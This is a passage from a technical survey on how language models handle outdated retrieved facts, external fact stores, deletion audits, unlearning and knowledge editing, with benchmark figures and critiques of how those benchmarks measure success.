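Replacing the whole index removes most of the outdated text at once, but real indexes usually gain new pages while the old ones stay, so they can contain contradictions. Suppose Peter Lund succeeds Ruth Havel at the Varnby Clock Museum, and the index holds an old page naming Havel and a new page naming Lund. If the system still answers "Ruth Havel", the search may have missed the new page, which is a retrieval failure. Or the model may have received both pages and used the old one, which is a mistake about dates, but the answer still came from the index. It counts as an override only if the model received the new page but answered from its weights.

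If a retrieval trace shows that both pages reached the model, the tester can remove the old page and ask again. If the answer changes to "Peter Lund", the mistake depended on the old page.

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *HoH*, a benchmark for this situation, by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. Software found sentences that had changed, a small model filtered out changes that were not factual, and a larger model wrote questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. The benchmark has 96,124 questions and a search engine that holds both old and new versions of the articles.

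The search engine often returned outdated documents, so there was a problem even before a model read anything. An ordinary keyword search put a current document among its top five results for 87% of questions, and an outdated one for 88%. When Ouyang and colleagues made the search favour recent documents, outdated ones appeared for only 50% of questions, which gave the model fewer chances to confuse dates. But the search also missed current documents more often, finding them for only 70% of questions.

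Next, they controlled which passages the model received. The prompt first held one current passage and two on a similar subject that did not contain the answer, and they then added an outdated passage. Every passage was dated, and they instructed the model to prefer the most recent information. The models could also say that they did not know, so the correct and wrong answers below do not add up to 100%.

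| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one added | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 80.8% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 68.5% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

Without the outdated passage, under 5% of answers were wrong, so models received the current passage but gave a wrong answer from their weights in under 5% of cases. Most of the errors in the other condition therefore depended on the outdated passage. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before these changes, so the outdated passage agreed with the weights. It may have influenced answers more for that reason.

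The order of the passages also affected accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B answered 88.0% of questions correctly with the newest passage first and 74.4% with the newest last. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, with 40.8% correct when the newest passage came first and 61.7% when it came last. Reordering the same passages changed the answers, so these models weren't choosing between them by date alone. When the 70B model correctly judged which passage was current and which was outdated, it answered 93.2% of questions correctly, compared with 24.7% when it got both judgements wrong. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that misjudging which passage is current is a large part of the problem.

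The benchmark's outdated passages are earlier versions of the same articles, so they resemble the current passages much more closely than old web pages usually resemble new ones. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may handle dates better.

### What an instruction to use only the store can do

Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, studied facts that change several times. Their store holds 513 dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025, and they chose models whose training data ended before 2024. For example, the title of world's richest person has seven entries, from Elon Musk through Bernard Arnault and Jeff Bezos to Larry Ellison and back to Musk.

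GPT-4o correctly answered 14.8% of questions about a single date without retrieved facts, and 86.7% with four retrieved facts in its prompt. On questions that needed several facts about one subject, such as everyone who held the title during 2024, its accuracy rose from 3.2% to only 50.5%. Some of those errors may be retrieval failures, because that title has five entries for 2024 and the prompt had room for only four facts. The scores don't distinguish retrieval failures from mistakes in ordering the facts.

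On questions about events before 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.3% without the store and 9.9% with it. The store held nothing from before 2024, and the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the retrieved facts. GPT-4o most likely scored lower because it followed this instruction and had no relevant facts to use, not because retrieval had wiped out what it knew.

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues found further support for this with Chronos, a retrieval system in which the model first writes statements about earlier events from its weights. The system adds these statements to the retrieved facts, and the model answers from the combined list. With GPT-4o, Chronos scored 64.0% on the older questions, but 6.3% without the first step. The weights still held the old facts, but the instruction kept the model from using them until they appeared as text.

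In Chronos, statements from the model's weights appear in the prompt in the same format as entries from the store. Someone tracing an answer who treated the whole prompt as retrieved material would wrongly attribute some facts to the store. A retrieval trace therefore has to record what the search returned before other parts of the system add to it.

### Where systems with web search fail

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% correctly without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own web search. With three other search tools, it scored between 36.1% and 43.1%, worse than without search. The results from those tools must have led the model to get some questions wrong that it could otherwise have answered correctly.

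To find the cause of each failure, they first checked whether the search results contained the needed information. If not, they checked whether the model had written a poor query or the search engine had failed to find the information with a good one. They then ran the model again with only the correct evidence. If it still failed, they recorded an interpretation failure. If it succeeded, they put the other documents back and counted a new failure as distraction.

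A single wrong answer could have problems at more than one stage. Among the reviewed failures, 88.9% of GPT-5.4's involved a problem after retrieval, and 27.8% involved the query or the search. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Distraction was the main problem. These percentages are based on few cases, since GPT-5.4 got only 43 of the 144 questions wrong, and some of those were counted wrong because of errors in the answer key, which was often out of date.

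The study has no separate category for cases where a model's weights override the evidence. A model that fails when given only the correct evidence may have misread it or answered from its weights, and the study counts both as interpretation failures. Distraction is easier to classify, because a model that answers correctly from the right page alone has not overridden that page. Its later failure therefore depends on the documents that the researchers put back, though its weights may still have contributed to its choice of a wrong document.

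Hu and colleagues also built fixed sets of documents to see what misleads models most. GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8% with only the correct evidence and 64.6% with outdated documents added. Its score fell to 55.6% when some of the added documents were recent but answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world. It scored 43.1% when the documents included fabricated claims and old pages with new dates, and 34.0% when the researchers also hid the web addresses.

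Models relied heavily on these outward signs. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated documents, without changing their text, lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Swapping the web addresses of genuine and fabricated documents lowered it by 23.6 points. These signs can therefore mislead anyone who tests a model by editing a store. If the tester changes "Ruth Havel" to "Peter Lund" on a page but leaves an old date on it, the model may rely on another page that still names Havel, and the tester could mistake that for an override.

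### Learning a store's answers in advance

A system can also learn from a text collection and then stop consulting it. *From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) describes ResMem, which does this to avoid storing and searching an index. The researchers started with Mistral-7B, a language model whose weights they kept fixed, and a December 2021 copy of Wikipedia. For each stretch of Wikipedia text, they used a keyword search to find related passages, had the model predict the text with those passages in its input, and saved its probabilities.

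They then trained a separate module with 1.54 billion parameters to have the same effect without the passages. At each token, the module takes the network's internal state and produces a correction $s$ to the model's scores $z$ for every possible next token:

$$p = \text{softmax}(z + \gamma s)$$

During training, $\gamma$ is 1, and the module learns corrections that bring $p$ close to the saved probabilities. For answering questions, the researchers use the value of $\gamma$ that works best on a separate set of questions. Setting $\gamma$ to zero restores the original model. The system does no search and needs no index.

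Across five sets of questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose only slightly, from 25.9% to 26.7%. At one fixed setting, the module corrected 704 of the original model's answers to 38,627 questions and replaced 381 correct answers with wrong ones. Some of the corrections may reflect better wording rather than new facts. Still, the design shows how a system's answers can agree with a text collection it no longer reads.

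Han and colleagues did not report what happens when the source text changes after training, but ResMem's design implies that a later edit to Wikipedia could not affect its answers unless someone retrained the module. If the module had learned that Ruth Havel directs the museum, the system would still give her name after someone edited the article to say Peter Lund.

An on/off test would not reveal this. Setting $\gamma$ to zero would remove the 704 corrected answers, and a tester could mistake that loss for evidence that the system still reads Wikipedia.

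## Deleting facts from models trained to look them up

Most language models have already learned many of the facts in their external store, so deleting an entry leaves a copy in the weights. Zhao and colleagues tried to keep that copy from forming in models that query a database while they write. Their 2025 paper called these models Large Memory Language Models (LMLMs). The final version, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026), kept the abbreviation but changed "Large" to "Limited", which fits better because the weights are supposed to hold few facts.

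If the method works, an operator can delete Ruth Havel's entry and the model will have no other source for her name. Later experiments tested whether the weights lack such facts. They also showed that other entries in the database can still supply an answer after someone deletes it.

### How training keeps a fact out of the weights

The training text was about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues first had GPT-4o mark the facts in a small set of passages, each as an entity, a relation and a value. Because GPT-4o could read a whole passage at once, it sometimes inserted a lookup that no model could have written from the preceding words alone. To remove these, the researchers briefly trained a smaller model on the annotations and discarded the lookups it predicted least well. They then trained another small model on the remaining examples and used it to annotate the rest of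 the text. The database entries came from the same annotations.

In the annotated version of the sentence "The director of the Varnby Clock Museum is Ruth Havel," a lookup comes just before the name. The name then appears twice, first as the value the database returns and then as part of the sentence.

| Part of the training text | Does it count in the loss? |
|---|---|
| "The director of the Varnby Clock Museum is" | Yes |
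| A marker that opens the lookup | Yes |
| The query: Varnby Clock Museum, Director | Yes |
| The returned value, "Ruth Havel", and a closing marker | No |
| "Ruth Havel" in the sentence itself | Yes |

If $V$ is the set of positions that hold returned values and closing markers, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \notin V} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The model therefore learns when to look something up and how to phrase the query, but training never rewards it for predicting the text the lookup returns. Training does reward it for predicting the second "Ruth Havel", but by then the name is already in its input a few tokens earlier, and copying it is much easier than memorising it.

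When answering, the model writes the sentence as far as "is" and then produces the marker and the query. If the closest entry's similarity to the query is at least 0.6, the software inserts that entry's value. Otherwise it inserts "unknown". The model then copies the inserted value, here "Ruth Havel", into the sentence.

This works only for the facts that the annotating model marked. If it missed Havel's name in another article, the LMLM would store the name in its weights when it trained on that article, as an ordinary language model does.

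### Searching with the network's own state

Facts don't always fit into an entity, a relation and a value, and a badly phrased query can miss an entry that exists. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. A stored value can be any short stretch of text that conveys a fact. The model produces a single marker instead of writing a query, and the software searches with the hidden state at that marker, which is the vector that the network's last layer computes there. The software then inserts the text of the closest entry if its similarity is at least 0.7. Otherwise, the model continues without a lookup and can answer from its weights.

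An ordinary hidden state would be a poor search query, so Feldman and colleagues added a second training objective. For each marked fact, a small model wrote a question that the fact answers, such as "Who directs the Varnby Clock Museum?" The network computes a vector $f_i$ at the marker in the document and a vector $q_i$ at the end of the question. For a batch of $B$ facts, the contrastive loss is

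$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{\exp(f_i \cdot q_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(f_i \cdot q_k/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(q_i \cdot f_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(q_i \cdot f_k/\tau)}\right]$$

The first term trains the network to match a place in a document to the right question among all the questions in the batch. The second term does the reverse. The constant $\tau$, here 0.07, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest wrong matches. Training minimises the next-token loss, again without the inserted facts, plus a quarter of the contrastive loss.

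The researchers built the store by running the finished model over the annotated text and saving the hidden state at each marker as a key, with the marked words as its value. Wikipedia alone produced about 240 million entries. A person can read every value and trace it to its source document, but cannot read the keys.

Feldman and colleagues also checked extracts from 25 articles and found that their annotation had missed 19 of 723 facts. The generated questions leaked facts in about 2% of the annotations. One asked what position Arun Kumar Sharma held "before becoming a reader", which reveals a later promotion. Because the questions are part of the training material, the model can store these leaked facts in its weights.

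### Answering without the store

To find out what the model had stored in its weights, Feldman and colleagues prevented it from producing lookup markers, so it had to answer in plain text. They also trained an ordinary model of the same size on the same Wikipedia text. The table gives the scores, in percent, for models with 360 million parameters.

| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM with store | Co-LMLM without store |
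|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (difficult factual questions) | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| PopQA (rare subjects only) | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| T-REx (completing a factual statement) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore (accuracy of written biographies) | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Every score falls sharply without the store, and the researchers concluded that the method "genuinely shifts factual knowledge from model weights to the external memory." The drops show that Co-LMLM relies on its store, but whether knowledge has left the weights depends on the comparison with the ordinary model, which shows what the weights would have learned under ordinary training.

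Removing the store causes the largest drop on SimpleQA, but that result is almost no evidence that the new training method keeps facts out of the weights. The ordinary model answered 3 of 1,000 questions correctly, and Co-LMLM without its store answered 7. An ordinary model of this size learns almost none of these facts, so the method had almost nothing to keep out. The PopQA and TriviaQA results are only slightly more informative, because the gaps between the two models are 2.7 and 1.5 points.

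The best evidence comes from T-REx, where an ordinary model completed 46.3% of the statements and Co-LMLM without its store completed 27.4%. The training seems to have kept many facts out of the weights, though it didn't keep out all of them. Some of the 27.4% may be guesses, since a model can often predict from the rest of a sentence that the missing word is "actor" or "French".

Without its store, Co-LMLM scored higher on FactScore than the ordinary model, but probably not because its weights hold more facts. FactScore measures the share of a biography's claims that a reference source supports, so a model can improve its score by making fewer specific claims.

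Feldman and colleagues also trained a pair of models on more text, 90 billion tokens from the web. The ordinary model's TriviaQA score rose from 7.5 to 18.6, while Co-LMLM's score without its store rose only from 6.0 to 9.2. The ordinary model learned many more facts from the extra text, but comparatively few of them ended up in Co-LMLM's weights.

The earlier LMLMs follow the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues' 382-million-parameter model completed 58.1% of T-REx statements with its database and 38.5% without it, while an ordinary model completed 52.0%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights.

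All these tests share a weakness with the experiment that switched off Engram's tables. They stop a model from looking facts up when it has always done so, which puts it in an unfamiliar state. Co-LMLM learned to produce a marker just before a fact. When the software blocks the marker, the model has to continue in a way it wasn't trained to, and it may fail to produce a fact that its weights do store.

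When lookups are allowed, Co-LMLM seems to rarely override what it retrieves. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 PopQA answers from the model trained on web text, 45 of which were wrong. In 32 of these, the search returned the wrong text. Asked who wrote *Rage*, for instance, the model received the name Bob Woodward and repeated it, but the question was about a different book with the same title. In another 12, the model never looked up the right thing, and in only one did it receive the right answer and fail to give it. However, the researchers did not test how the model handles conflicts by adding counterfactual entries to the store.

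### Forgetting ten invented authors

Both teams tested deletion on TOFU, a 2024 benchmark with 20 question-answer pairs for each of 200 authors, all invented so that no model can have learned about them beforehand. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs, try to make it forget some of the authors, and compare it with a reference model that never trained on those authors. They then use a statistical test to check whether the two models behave differently. By convention, a p-value above 0.05, meaning no significant difference, counts as successful forgetting.

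Zhao and colleagues used the version of TOFU in which the model must forget 5% of the material, or ten authors. They taught an existing model, Llama 3.2 1B, to use lookups, then trained it on the TOFU questions with the returned values left out of the loss. To make it forget, they deleted the ten authors' entries from the database without changing the weights. The model passed the test and performed as well as before on everything else. Feldman and colleagues got the same result with Co-LMLM.

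For comparison, both teams used Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which trains an ordinary model to make the unwanted answers less likely. NPO damaged the models' other abilities, including their knowledge of authors they were supposed to remember. Deleting facts from a store had a real advantage over NPO because it took no training and harmed nothing else.

The result is weaker evidence that the facts are gone, because a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test did not detect a difference. The fictional authors were also an easy case, because facts about them first appeared in training designed to keep those facts out of the weights. Real people appear in many documents, including some that the annotation may have missed.

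Zhao and colleagues also tracked how well the model could predict the returned values during this training. A model trained with the ordinary loss soon learned to predict them, while the LMLM stayed bad at it, as one would expect if its weights hadn't stored the values. But the LMLM had never been trained to produce anything at that position, so it might have done badly even on some facts that its weights had stored.

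TOFU also reports a single p-value for all the deleted facts together. If the model still answers a few questions about a deleted author, the p-value doesn't show whether the answers came from the weights or from something left in the database.

### An audit with three states

In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) designed a test that separates these two sources. They asked the released 382-million-parameter LMLM each question in three states.

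| State | Entry in the database | Lookups |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | Present | On |
| DEL-ON | Deleted | On |
| DEL-OFF | Deleted | Off |

Write a fact as $f = (s, r, o)$, where $s$ is the subject, $r$ the relation and $o$ the object, which is the correct answer. Let $Y(f, c)$ be the model's answer in state $c$, and let $\mathbb{I}[\cdot]$ be 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Parametric leakage is

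$$L(f) = \mathbb{I}\big[Y(f, \text{DEL-OFF}) = o\big]$$

and what Raeesi and Roed call retrieval-mediated correctness is

$$R(f) = \mathbb{I}\big[Y(f, \text{DEL-ON}) = o \ \text{and}\ Y(f, \text{DEL-OFF}) \neq o\big]$$

Suppose someone deletes the entry that names Ruth Havel as the museum's director. If the model still names her with lookups off, $L = 1$ and the name must have come from the weights. If it names her only with lookups on, $R = 1$ and something else in the database must have contributed to the answer.

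For each fact, the researchers deleted the entry along with every version of it under another name, such as "USA" for "United States", and checked that none remained. They also recorded a retrieval trace for each question. Besides facts from the LMLM's own database, they used twelve small databases about countries, politicians and sports, with four versions for each subject designed to make deletion harder in different ways. The table shows how often the model gave the correct answer before deletion, and how often it still did so afterward by either route ($L + R$).

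| Database | What it contains | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | One entry per fact | 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | The same facts, only under alternative names | 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision | Base, plus similar entries with different answers | 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | Base, plus differently worded entries with the same answer | 33% | 13.6% |
| LMLM's own | Facts taken from Wikipedia | 46% | 0.7% |

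Across 12,228 comparisons of DEL-ON and DEL-OFF, the model gave the deleted answer 14 times (0.11%) with lookups off. Almost all the answers that survived deletion therefore depended on lookups. The wording of the question made little difference, as between 6.1% and 9.9% of answers survived across six prompt styles.

### How a neighbouring entry restores a deleted answer

One of the Noise databases contains two entries about the American capital, "United States, Capital" and "Government of United States, Seat of Government", both with the value "Washington, D.C." Raeesi and Roed deleted the first. Their procedure didn't identify the second as the same fact because its subject and relation are different. When the model next looked up the capital of the United States, the software found the entry about the seat of government as the closest match and returned "Washington, D.C.", which the model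 copied as usual.

The model still took its answer from the store, as it had been trained to do. The entry was gone, but the deletion was incomplete in any sense that a user would care about. In one of the Collision databases, the search instead returned the entry for the country's largest city, and the model named New York City as the capital. A deletion can thus replace a correct answer with a wrong one when the model should have given no answer.

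Raeesi and Roed also counted what they call retrieval artifacts, cases where the model gives the deleted answer although the trace contains no entry equivalent to the deleted fact. The artifact rate matched the average of $R$ almost exactly in every database. This looks like a discovery, but the researchers prove that it follows from the definitions. Let $G(f)$ be 1 if the trace contains an equivalent entry and 0 otherwise. The artifact indicator is

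$$A(f) = \mathbb{I}\big[Y(f, \text{DEL-ON}) = o\big]\,\big(1 - G(f)\big)$$

If the deletion removed every equivalent entry, the search can't return one, so $G(f) = 0$ and $A(f)$ is 1 whenever the DEL-ON answer is correct. If the weights don't leak the fact either, $R(f)$ is 1 in exactly the same cases. The match therefore confirms that the deletion removed everything it was designed to remove, but it adds no evidence that neighbouring entries caused the answers. To show that a neighbouring entry caused the answer for a particular fact, a tester would have to delete that entry too and ask again.

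The audit may have made the problem look worse because its version of the search system returned the closest entry however weak the match. Zhao and colleagues' system rejects matches with a similarity below 0.6. This difference may also explain why 3.7% of answers survived in the Base databases, which hold only one entry per fact. If the entry for one country's official language is deleted, the closest remaining entry may be about a neighbouring country with the same language. A strict threshold would probably block many of these accidental matches, though a close paraphrase could still get through.

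In other respects the averages understate the problem. The 13.6% for Noise is an average over three databases, and on the politicians database the model answered almost nothing correctly even before deletion. On the countries database, the model still gave between 23% and 46% of the deleted answers, depending on how the question was worded. For direct questions, the model's score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell only from 0.63 to 0.47.

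The 0.7% for the LMLM's own database is not very reassuring either. It comes from 100 facts, and Raeesi and Roed leave an audit of all 54.6 million entries to future work. Zhao and colleagues report that the database has 8.5 million different relations, which suggests that it expresses many relations in several ways and so may resemble the Noise databases more than Base. Co-LMLM's store could be harder still to clean, because it adds an entry for every marked mention of a fact. An operator can easily remove all the entries from one document, but entries containing Ruth Havel's name may come from hundreds of documents.

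Raeesi and Roed suggest deleting every entry within a certain similarity of the target, or storing each fact once and having all its paraphrases point to that record. The first method could also delete other facts. For example, the entry for the largest American city is similar enough to the entry for the capital to be mistaken for it, so both might be erased.

A deleted fact can also be inferred from entries that remain. Suppose one entry gives Ruth Havel's employer as the Varnby Clock Museum and another gives her occupation as museum director. Neither states the deleted fact, but together they suggest it. The audit didn't test this kind of inference. Researchers who remove facts from ordinary models' weights face the same problem. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) argues that a test of forgetting has to cover the related facts that support the deleted one. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026)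 describes a method that maps the chains of facts leading to the target and removes enough facts to break every chain.

### How much the 0.11% proves

The audit's 12,228 comparisons cover only 2,038 database entries, each tested with six wordings, and many entries appear in more than one version of a database. The audit is therefore smaller than the total suggests. In three of the thirteen databases, which account for almost a quarter of the comparisons, the model got at most about 1% right even before deletion. A leakage rate near zero means little in those databases because the model had almost no correct answers to lose.

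Leaving those cases out doesn't change the result much. Across all the databases, the model was right before deletion about 4,500 times. Even if all 14 leaks were among these, the leak rate would be only 0.3%. Repeating each fact six times also makes the statistical tests overstate how certain the results are. But in the Noise databases, 418 answers were correct only with lookups on and at most four only with lookups off, a difference far too large for the repetition to explain.

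The scoring method is a more serious concern. Raeesi and Roed counted a leak only when the model's whole answer matched the correct one. In the Base database about countries, prompts that asked the model to continue a sentence produced no leaks by this standard. Yet with lookups off, the model's outputs for these prompts contained on average 18% of the words in the correct answers. Some of these matches may be chance, but a more lenient test would probably have found more leakage.

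The way the audit switched lookups off could also have hidden leakage. The model could still make a lookup, but the software returned "unknown". In training, the words after a lookup had always followed from the returned value, and Zhao and colleagues say that they never trained the model to handle "unknown". An LMLM whose weights held Ruth Havel's name might therefore copy "unknown" into the sentence, and the audit would record no leakage.

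Zhao and colleagues' own results suggest that this matters. Without its database, their model of the same size correctly completed 38.5% of T-REx statements. T-REx is easier, and its scoring accepts the right word anywhere among the first five, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, the weights clearly hold more facts than a leakage rate of 0.11% suggests. The audit is good evidence that this LMLM, running as designed, rarely repeats a deleted fact from its weights, but much weaker evidence that the weights don't contain the fact. The difference matters if somebody later retrains the model or removes the lookups.

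### Stronger controls from a different design

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, keep facts in the weights but try to store each source's facts separately. They trained a model with a billion parameters on about six million Wikipedia articles. Some neurons in each layer were active for every article. For each article, a fixed formula also chose 100 others, called sinks, from a pool of 8,000. Articles can share sinks, but each sink is active for only a small fraction of articles, so training on the rest disturbs it less. Facts found in only one article are therefore stored mostly in that article's sinks. To make the model forget the article, the researchers run it with the sinks of the most similar other article instead. The model still has a set of sinks active, as it did in training, which avoids much of the unfamiliar state that complicates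 the LMLM tests.

Their experiments include two controls that would have strengthened the LMLM audit. One is a model retrained without the articles to be deleted. It could still predict some facts that had appeared only in those articles, because they followed from other knowledge. A correct answer after deletion can therefore be a good guess, and the retrained model shows how often to expect one. Overall, switching an article's sinks gave results close to those of the retrained model.

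The other control tests relearning. Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on the Harry Potter books along with other text, disabled the books' sinks, and then trained it again on part of the books. It improved on the remaining parts no faster than a model that had never seen the books. An ordinary model that had been trained to forget the books with NPO recovered within ten training steps, which suggests that it had still contained the knowledge. A similar test could settle the doubt about LMLMs. Researchers could train one to answer some questions without lookups, then ask it about deleted facts that this training didn't cover, and compare its answers with those of a model that had never seen those facts.

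Ghosal and colleagues tested the design only at a billion parameters, and someone has to decide before training what counts as a source. The design removes whole sources, whereas an LMLM's operator can delete a single fact. If two articles name Ruth Havel as the museum's director, removing one of them will leave her name in the model.

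## Rewriting single facts and following the consequences

An operator can remove a fact from a readable database by deleting its entry. In most models, facts sit in the weights or in a learned table, where no entry has a label. Knowledge editing means changing a single fact a model states without retraining the whole model. People want to use it to correct outdated answers with little compute, but it also tests where answers come from. If changing a few numbers changes an answer, those numbers have some control over it. To find out how much, researchers also have to check the answers to other questions that depend on the same fact.

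### Where an edit can go

The best-known method for editing ordinary weights is ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. It relies on causal tracing, a way of finding where a network recalls a fact. Take the sentence "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", which a model should complete with "French". Researchers run the model normally, then run it again with the vectors for the actress's name corrupted. In a third run, they keep the corruption but restore the original vector at one token position $q$ and one layer $\ell$. If $p$ is the probability of "French", the effect of that vector is

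$$\text{IE}(\ell, q) = p^{\text{restore}}(\ell, q) - p^{\text{corr}}$$

The vector that matters most is often at the last token of the name, because by then the network can combine the parts of the name. In Cheng and colleagues' example, "Diana, Princess of Wales", the first two layers treat "Wales" as the country, and it takes several more to represent the person.

ROME then changes one matrix $W$ in a feed-forward layer. At the last token of the name, this matrix receives a vector $k$ and returns $Wk$. Gradient descent finds a vector $v^*$ that would make the model answer "English" instead, and ROME changes the matrix so that it returns $v^*$. As Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) write it in *EngramEdit*, the change is

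$$\Delta W = \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

The matrix $C$ comes from the vectors that the layer receives on other text. It keeps changes to the layer's other outputs small, but those changes add up. Zhang and colleagues report that even a corrected version of ROME slowly makes a model worse at other tasks as the number of edits grows.

Other methods leave the weights alone. SERAC keeps edits in a separate cache, and IKE puts the new fact in the prompt with some worked examples. Such an edit is an entry in an external store, and the model can fail to find or follow it. Another option is to edit a memory layer, whose vectors are part of the network. The network reads each vector only at certain tokens, so an edit should affect less of what the model does.

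### The usual scores

Researchers usually report three scores. Efficacy is the success rate on the prompts used for editing. Generalization is the success rate on paraphrases, such as "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language". Specificity is the success rate on unrelated facts that should stay the same, such as the native language of Montesquieu.

What counts as success varies. CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false changes like the one above, compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers:

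$$\text{score}(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An edit counts as successful if the model scores the new answer higher than the old one. A model can pass this test even if it would write a third answer. Another common benchmark, ZsRE, checks the answer token by token and gives the model the correct earlier tokens, which is also easier than writing the answer unaided.

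### Why repeating the new fact is weak evidence

An editing method searches for a change that makes the model produce "English" after a sentence about Danielle Darrieux. When the model then produces "English", this shows that the search worked, but the edit may have only tied her name to the word.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested this by adding the word "not". They applied nine weight editors to two models, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. One editor was MEMIT, a successor to ROME that writes many facts at once. On CounterFact, MEMIT made Llama 3 8B give the new answer to 98.2% of the ordinary prompts, but also to 69.4% of the negated ones, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The researchers then edited with negated sentences, such as one saying that her language is not English. After these edits, the model answered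 81.5% of the ordinary prompts with the word that the edit had ruled out.

They describe this as a complete collapse on every dataset, which is too strong, because on one of the four, Llama gave the new answer to at most 8.2% of the negated prompts. Unedited language models can also mishandle "not", so the test needs a comparison with facts a model learned in training.

In their other test, which is harder to explain away, they asked the edited models whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen 2.5 7B completed 93.4% of the CounterFact prompts with the new answer but judged the matching statement correctly only 37.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The model mostly rejected the new facts, even though it could usually complete prompts with them.

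### Questions that depend on an edited fact

*MQuAKE* (2023) is a benchmark of questions that combine two to four facts, some of them edited. In one case, the researchers change Fernando Santos's citizenship from Portugal to the United Kingdom, and the United Kingdom's head of state from Elizabeth II to Emmerson Mnangagwa. They then ask for the head of state of the country where Santos is a citizen. The answer should change from Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa to Mnangagwa. The editing method never trained on this question, so the model can't answer it just by linking one name to one word.

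Models with edited weights could usually repeat their new facts but failed the questions that followed from them. MeLLo, a system introduced with the benchmark, did much better. It keeps the edits in an external memory and has the model break each question into steps. But the task is still hard when there are many edits. Using GPT-4o, the system described in *MIRAGE* (2026) scored 54.77% on a revised version of the benchmark when there was one edit and 23.95% when there were 100.

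A model can get such a question wrong even if the edit worked, because it may not know the other fact the question depends on. If an edit makes Santos a citizen of the United Kingdom, a model that never knew who leads the United Kingdom still can't say who leads Santos's country. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the two-step question separately. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) counts a multi-step answer as correct if it is more probable than the original one, so an editing method can score well just by making the original answer unlikely.

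### Edits that a passage can undo

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested whether an edited model would still pick its new answer when the old one was presented next to it. They first asked Llama 3 8B questions from ZsRE and had it write passages from memory supporting its answers. They then asked each question again with the passage included, and kept only the questions on which the model repeated its answer. For example, the model's answer for who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene was someone called Aubert. The edit was meant to change this to the correct answer, John Russell Hind.

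They tested three weight editors on the 1,000 questions left after filtering. Each edited model first wrote its answer freely, then answered a multiple-choice question that offered the old answer, the new one and, in some versions, "not sure". They repeated the multiple-choice test with a passage in the prompt. The table shows how often, in percent, each model gave the new answer.

| Model | Writes it freely | Chooses it, no passage | Chooses it, passage supports old answer | Chooses it, passage supports new answer |
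|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | 33.7 | 14.0 | 88.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 88.9 |

Gu and colleagues use the term "surface compliance" for cases where a model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it. The pattern is clear in models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit. The RLEdit model wrote the new answer 72.5% of the time but chose it only about 8 percentage points more often than the unedited model did.

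AlphaEdit seems to work until the prompt includes a passage supporting the old answer. The edited model then chooses the new answer only 5.9% of the time. This is a serious problem in practice, because an old page about Ruth Havel left in a company's search index could undo an edit that names Peter Lund. The drop is weaker evidence that the old answer survived in the weights. The unedited model also followed the passages, in both directions, and a model that simply repeats what it has just read would do the same whatever its weights held. The comparison between the two models is more informative. The unedited model chose the new answer 14.0% of the time, more often than the edited one, so the edit seems to have made the model depend more on its prompt. The researchers suspect that these editing methods mainly weaken the original fact rather than precisely overwrite it.

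They also edited the same facts three times, first to the correct answers, then to false ones, then back to the correct ones. After the first round, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the correct answer 79.4% of the time. After the third round, which repeated the first round's edits, it did so only 56.8% of the time. Reversing an edit to the weights leaves traces of the edits in between, whereas restoring an old copy of a text index brings back exactly the old index.

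The study covers only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. It also leaves out editing methods that use a cache, so it doesn't show whether edits in a separate store are more stable.

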